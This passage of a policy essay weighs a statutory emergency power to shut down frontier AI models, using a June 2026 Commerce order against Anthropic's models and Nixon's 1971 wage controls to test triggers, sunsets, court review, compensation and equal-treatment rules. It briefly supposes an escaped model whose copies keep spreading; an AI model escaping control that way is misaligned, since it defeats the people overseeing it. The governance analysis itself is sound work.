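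John Locke wrote in 1689 that legislatures are "too numerous" and "too slow" for a crisis. Abraham Lincoln acted on much the same view in 1861. While Congress was out of session, he blockaded Southern ports and enlarged the army and navy on his own authority, trusting that Congress would ratify these measures. Congress later approved the military expansion, according to the Congressional Research Service.

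The argument about speed fits AI well, since the attack on Hugging Face was over in three days. But speed only justifies letting the executive act first. Congress and the courts can usually act by the second or third week, and most of the 47 American emergencies have lasted for years, which gave Congress time to act. The argument about information is weaker for AI because companies often know more about their models than officials do. Public opinion is also a poor check on an order sent in a private letter to one company, as in June 2026, when voters could not read it.

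Another argument for standby powers doesn't require much trust in officials. Officials who lack a suitable power will use an unsuitable one, and the result may be blunter and less accountable than an order under a law written for the purpose. The June 2026 order partly supports this, since a restriction on foreigners took two models away from Americans too. Rozenshtein concluded that if Washington intends to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to set standards and define a process.

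But officials might have used export law even if a better power had existed, and the AI Kill Switch Act would still let them do so. The improvisation argument therefore supports a purpose-built power only if the new law stops officials from using export law instead.

Improvised powers also have an unintended advantage in being easier to challenge. When the government lifted the order, it was facing a lawsuit over a legal theory no court had tested. The lawsuit may have made little difference, because Rozenshtein thought the government already wanted a quick settlement, since a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Under a clear statute, though, officials might have held out longer.

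### Weighing the two cases

The disagreement is easier to see as a sum. A standby power is worth having if

$$p \times B > \Delta q \times M + c$$

Here *p* is the chance in a given year that the government legitimately needs the power, and *B* is the loss that the power then prevents. Δ*q* is how much the power raises the yearly chance of misuse, *M* is the loss from each misuse, and *c* is the yearly cost of upkeep, such as staff and drills.

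The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the government needs the power in 2% of years, or about once in 50, and it averts a loss of $100 billion. Suppose also that the power adds five percentage points to the yearly chance of misuse, that each misuse costs $20 billion, and that upkeep costs $0.1 billion. The expected benefit is $2 billion a year and the expected cost is $1.1 billion, so the power is worth having. It stops being worth having when the added chance of misuse reaches

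$$\Delta q = \frac{2 - 0.1}{20} = 9.5\%$$

Posner and Vermeule would expect a large *B* and a small Δ*q*, because they think presidents act with or without a statute. The Brennan Center's record suggests a larger Δ*q*.

As a rough check, if officials used an AI power unlawfully in 13% of activations, the cross-country average, they would have to activate it about seven times in ten years for the yearly chance of misuse to reach 9.5%. A democracy might do better than average. But the 13% excludes lawful orders given for a bad purpose, so the true rate of misuse could be higher.

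The result also depends on whether the order works. If a shutdown would contain the danger only half the time, *B* falls to $50 billion and the benefit to $1 billion, which no longer covers the cost. Drills and working contacts at cloud providers can therefore strengthen the case for the power as much as a limit on misuse can.

Δ*q* includes only the misuse that a new power would add. Existing powers can already be misused. In March 2026, a federal judge found that the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation. If a new law replaced a looser one, Δ*q* could be negative, and that alone might make the power worth having.

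The formula leaves out honest mistakes, among other things. Two false alarms a year at $0.5 billion each would turn the $0.9 billion surplus into a small loss. It also leaves out fear, which affects both sides of the calculation at once, because governments are most likely to need the power and most tempted to misuse it in the same bad year.

Lasting harm to democracy is the hardest cost to estimate in dollars. A misuse that helps a government escape the next election makes every later misuse easier, so a fixed cost per misuse understates the harm. A yearly chance of only 1 in 10,000 of a $9 trillion loss would cancel the surplus, while an equal chance that the power averts a catastrophe of that size would double it. Because nobody can estimate such chances well, it makes more sense to ask which safeguards reduce the risk of misuse without delaying a justified order by much.

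### Triggers and a second decision-maker

A narrow trigger causes no delay when officials already know the facts, and perhaps days of delay when they have to establish them. Such a trigger would probably have made a difference in June 2026 if it had been the only route to a shutdown that Congress allowed. California's proposed test, for example, would have been hard to meet, because there was little public evidence of an imminent catastrophe. Almost any trigger would have mattered in 1971, because the law on wage and price controls had none. Prices were rising more slowly when Nixon imposed the controls than when he signed the law, so a trigger tied to accelerating inflation would have stopped him.

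A trigger limits a power much less if the official who wants the power also decides whether the trigger has been met, so it would help to have one person declare an emergency and another act on it. Section 215A, the grid law, separates these roles only formally, because the president, who declares the emergency, can dismiss the energy secretary, who gives the orders. An AI law could instead require the government's testers at CAISI to certify the danger before the Commerce Department suspends a model. The testers might need only hours if they had regular access to the model, but days otherwise, and the law could allow a one-day hold in the meantime. They would also need protection from pressure, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which would be asking for the certificate.

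Requiring a second decision-maker to agree might well have changed the outcome in June, since Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. In 1971 the natural second decision-maker was the Federal Reserve. Its chairman, Arthur Burns, would probably have agreed, since he had publicly called for a policy to restrain wages and prices.

### Sunsets and rising majorities

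A sunset clause has no drawback at the start of an emergency, but it becomes a problem if the danger outlasts the order and nobody can agree to renew it. In November 2026, the law professor Somin urged Congress in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* to begin limiting presidents' emergency powers. His proposals include short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer review by courts, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). The table shows when four time limits would have ended the two measures without a renewal.

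| Limit | June 2026 order, issued 12 June | Wage and price controls, imposed 15 August 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days, roughly Britain's limit without a vote in Parliament | 19 June | 22 August 1971 |
| 15 days, as in section 215A | 27 June | 30 August 1971 |
| 30 days, as in the ARTICLE ONE Act | 12 July | 14 September 1971 |
| One year, as in the National Emergencies Act | 12 June 2027 | 15 August 1972 |
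| Actual end | 30 June | End of April 1974 |

Only the two shortest limits would have affected the Anthropic order. A seven-day limit would have forced officials to produce new evidence by 19 June, the day after four House members sent questions about the original evidence. The ARTICLE ONE Act's 30-day limit would suit the long emergencies on the Brennan Center's list much better. A House committee unanimously approved an earlier version of the act in 2024, but the House never voted on it.

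A sunset clause would have limited Nixon's 1971 controls less than the table suggests, because the controls were popular at first and Congress extended the law twice when he asked. "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), by the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman, proposed making emergency powers harder to extend over time, with terrorist attacks in mind. The president could act alone for a week or two, and a simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and any further extension 80%. On that schedule, Nixon's controls would have needed 80% from about the spring of 1972, so just over a fifth of the members could have ended them two years early.

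Rising majorities would not have affected the June order, which lasted 18 days and would have faced at most one ordinary vote. They would also be risky in a long AI emergency. If copies of an escaped model were still spreading after eight months, a small minority could end the government's power to pursue them. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring rising majorities only for orders against companies that still control their systems.

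Presidents could also evade any time limit by declaring a new emergency over the same facts. In 2012 Barack Obama declared an emergency over Russian uranium that in practice protected the same property as a 2000 declaration, which then expired. That substitution looks harmless, but an AI law should require new facts for a new declaration.

### Courts, compensation and published reasons

An order can stay in force while a court reviews it, so review need not delay the order, but slow review hurts the company. Courts often decide emergency cases too slowly to help, and the June order ended before any court had ruled on it. Congress could require a hearing within three days and a decision within ten. If Anthropic had sued under such a rule on Monday 15 June, it would have had a ruling by 25 June, five days before the government relented. It would have had a fair chance of winning, because the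 idea that remote use of a model is an export had weak legal support. Fast review did not help the meat cutters in 1971, when a court heard their challenge within weeks and upheld the law.

Judges also have to be willing to examine the facts. In the tariff case, the Trump administration argued that courts could not question whether an emergency existed. One appeals judge replied, "If they're not reviewable, how are they limits?" In 2025 a Trump-appointed judge rejected the claim that a Venezuelan gang was invading the country, and in 2026 another court examined whether an electricity emergency was real. Posner and Vermeule's point that judges lack information is more persuasive for a dispute about jailbreaks than for one about a coal plant. A court could partly fill that gap by appointing its own technical expert.

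Officials may hesitate to issue an order if their department has to pay compensation, even when they should act at once. Congress could avoid this by paying from a central fund, though officials would then have less reason to be careful. A sensible rule would compensate the developer only if a later review found the order unjustified, so that a careless company could not profit from an emergency it caused. Customers such as hospitals could receive some compensation either way. In June, compensation would probably have reduced the harm without preventing the order. In 1971 it would have been unworkable, because the wage and price freeze covered the whole economy and the government could not have compensated everyone.

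Publishing reasons takes a few hours. Officials can leave out technical details that would help an attacker and give them to the company and the court in private. In June, published reasons would have helped considerably, because the letter and officials' public statements stressed different dangers. Outside experts could also have tested much earlier whether other models had the same flaw. The law should hold officials to the reasons they published, so that they cannot substitute better ones in court. A duty to give reasons would have changed nothing about Nixon's freeze, because he announced it on television and the public liked it.

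Requiring officials to publish their emergency orders does not expose threats to issue them. If the disputed report about Nvidia is accurate, officials discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage without issuing an order. Congress could require officials to record each time they mention an emergency power to a company and to send that record to an inspector general. Some would ignore the rule, but a company could also file its own account.

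### Equal treatment of rivals

The last safeguard would require officials who restrict one company's model to restrict every model with the same dangerous ability, or to explain why not. To avoid delaying the first order, the law could give testers three days to run the same test on competing models. A rival could slow the comparison by refusing access, so developers would have to agree to such tests in advance.

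This rule would probably have changed the events of June 2026 more than any other except an exclusive trigger. If the government's testers had confirmed Anthropic's finding that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, officials would have had to restrict several large companies at once or drop the order, and they would have found it harder to hide a grudge. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Hegseth, whose department had already fallen out with Anthropic, celebrated the order and wrote that "every passing day proves why that was the right move" to have expelled the company. Commerce issued the order, and Hegseth's remark doesn't prove its motive, but a comparison of models would have made the motive matter less.

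An equal-treatment rule would have made no difference in 1971, when the wage and price freeze already applied to nearly everyone. Such a rule can also make a bad order worse, because a determined official may shut down four models instead of one, so it should come with a short sunset.

The rule matters most if officials themselves are plotting to seize power. Officials who wanted to keep one friendly developer running would have to show that that developer's system lacked the ability that justified closing the others. This works only if the testers are independent of the plotters, and a government willing to break the law could ignore their results. But it would then have to break the law openly, while staff at the other companies still had working systems and a reason to resist.
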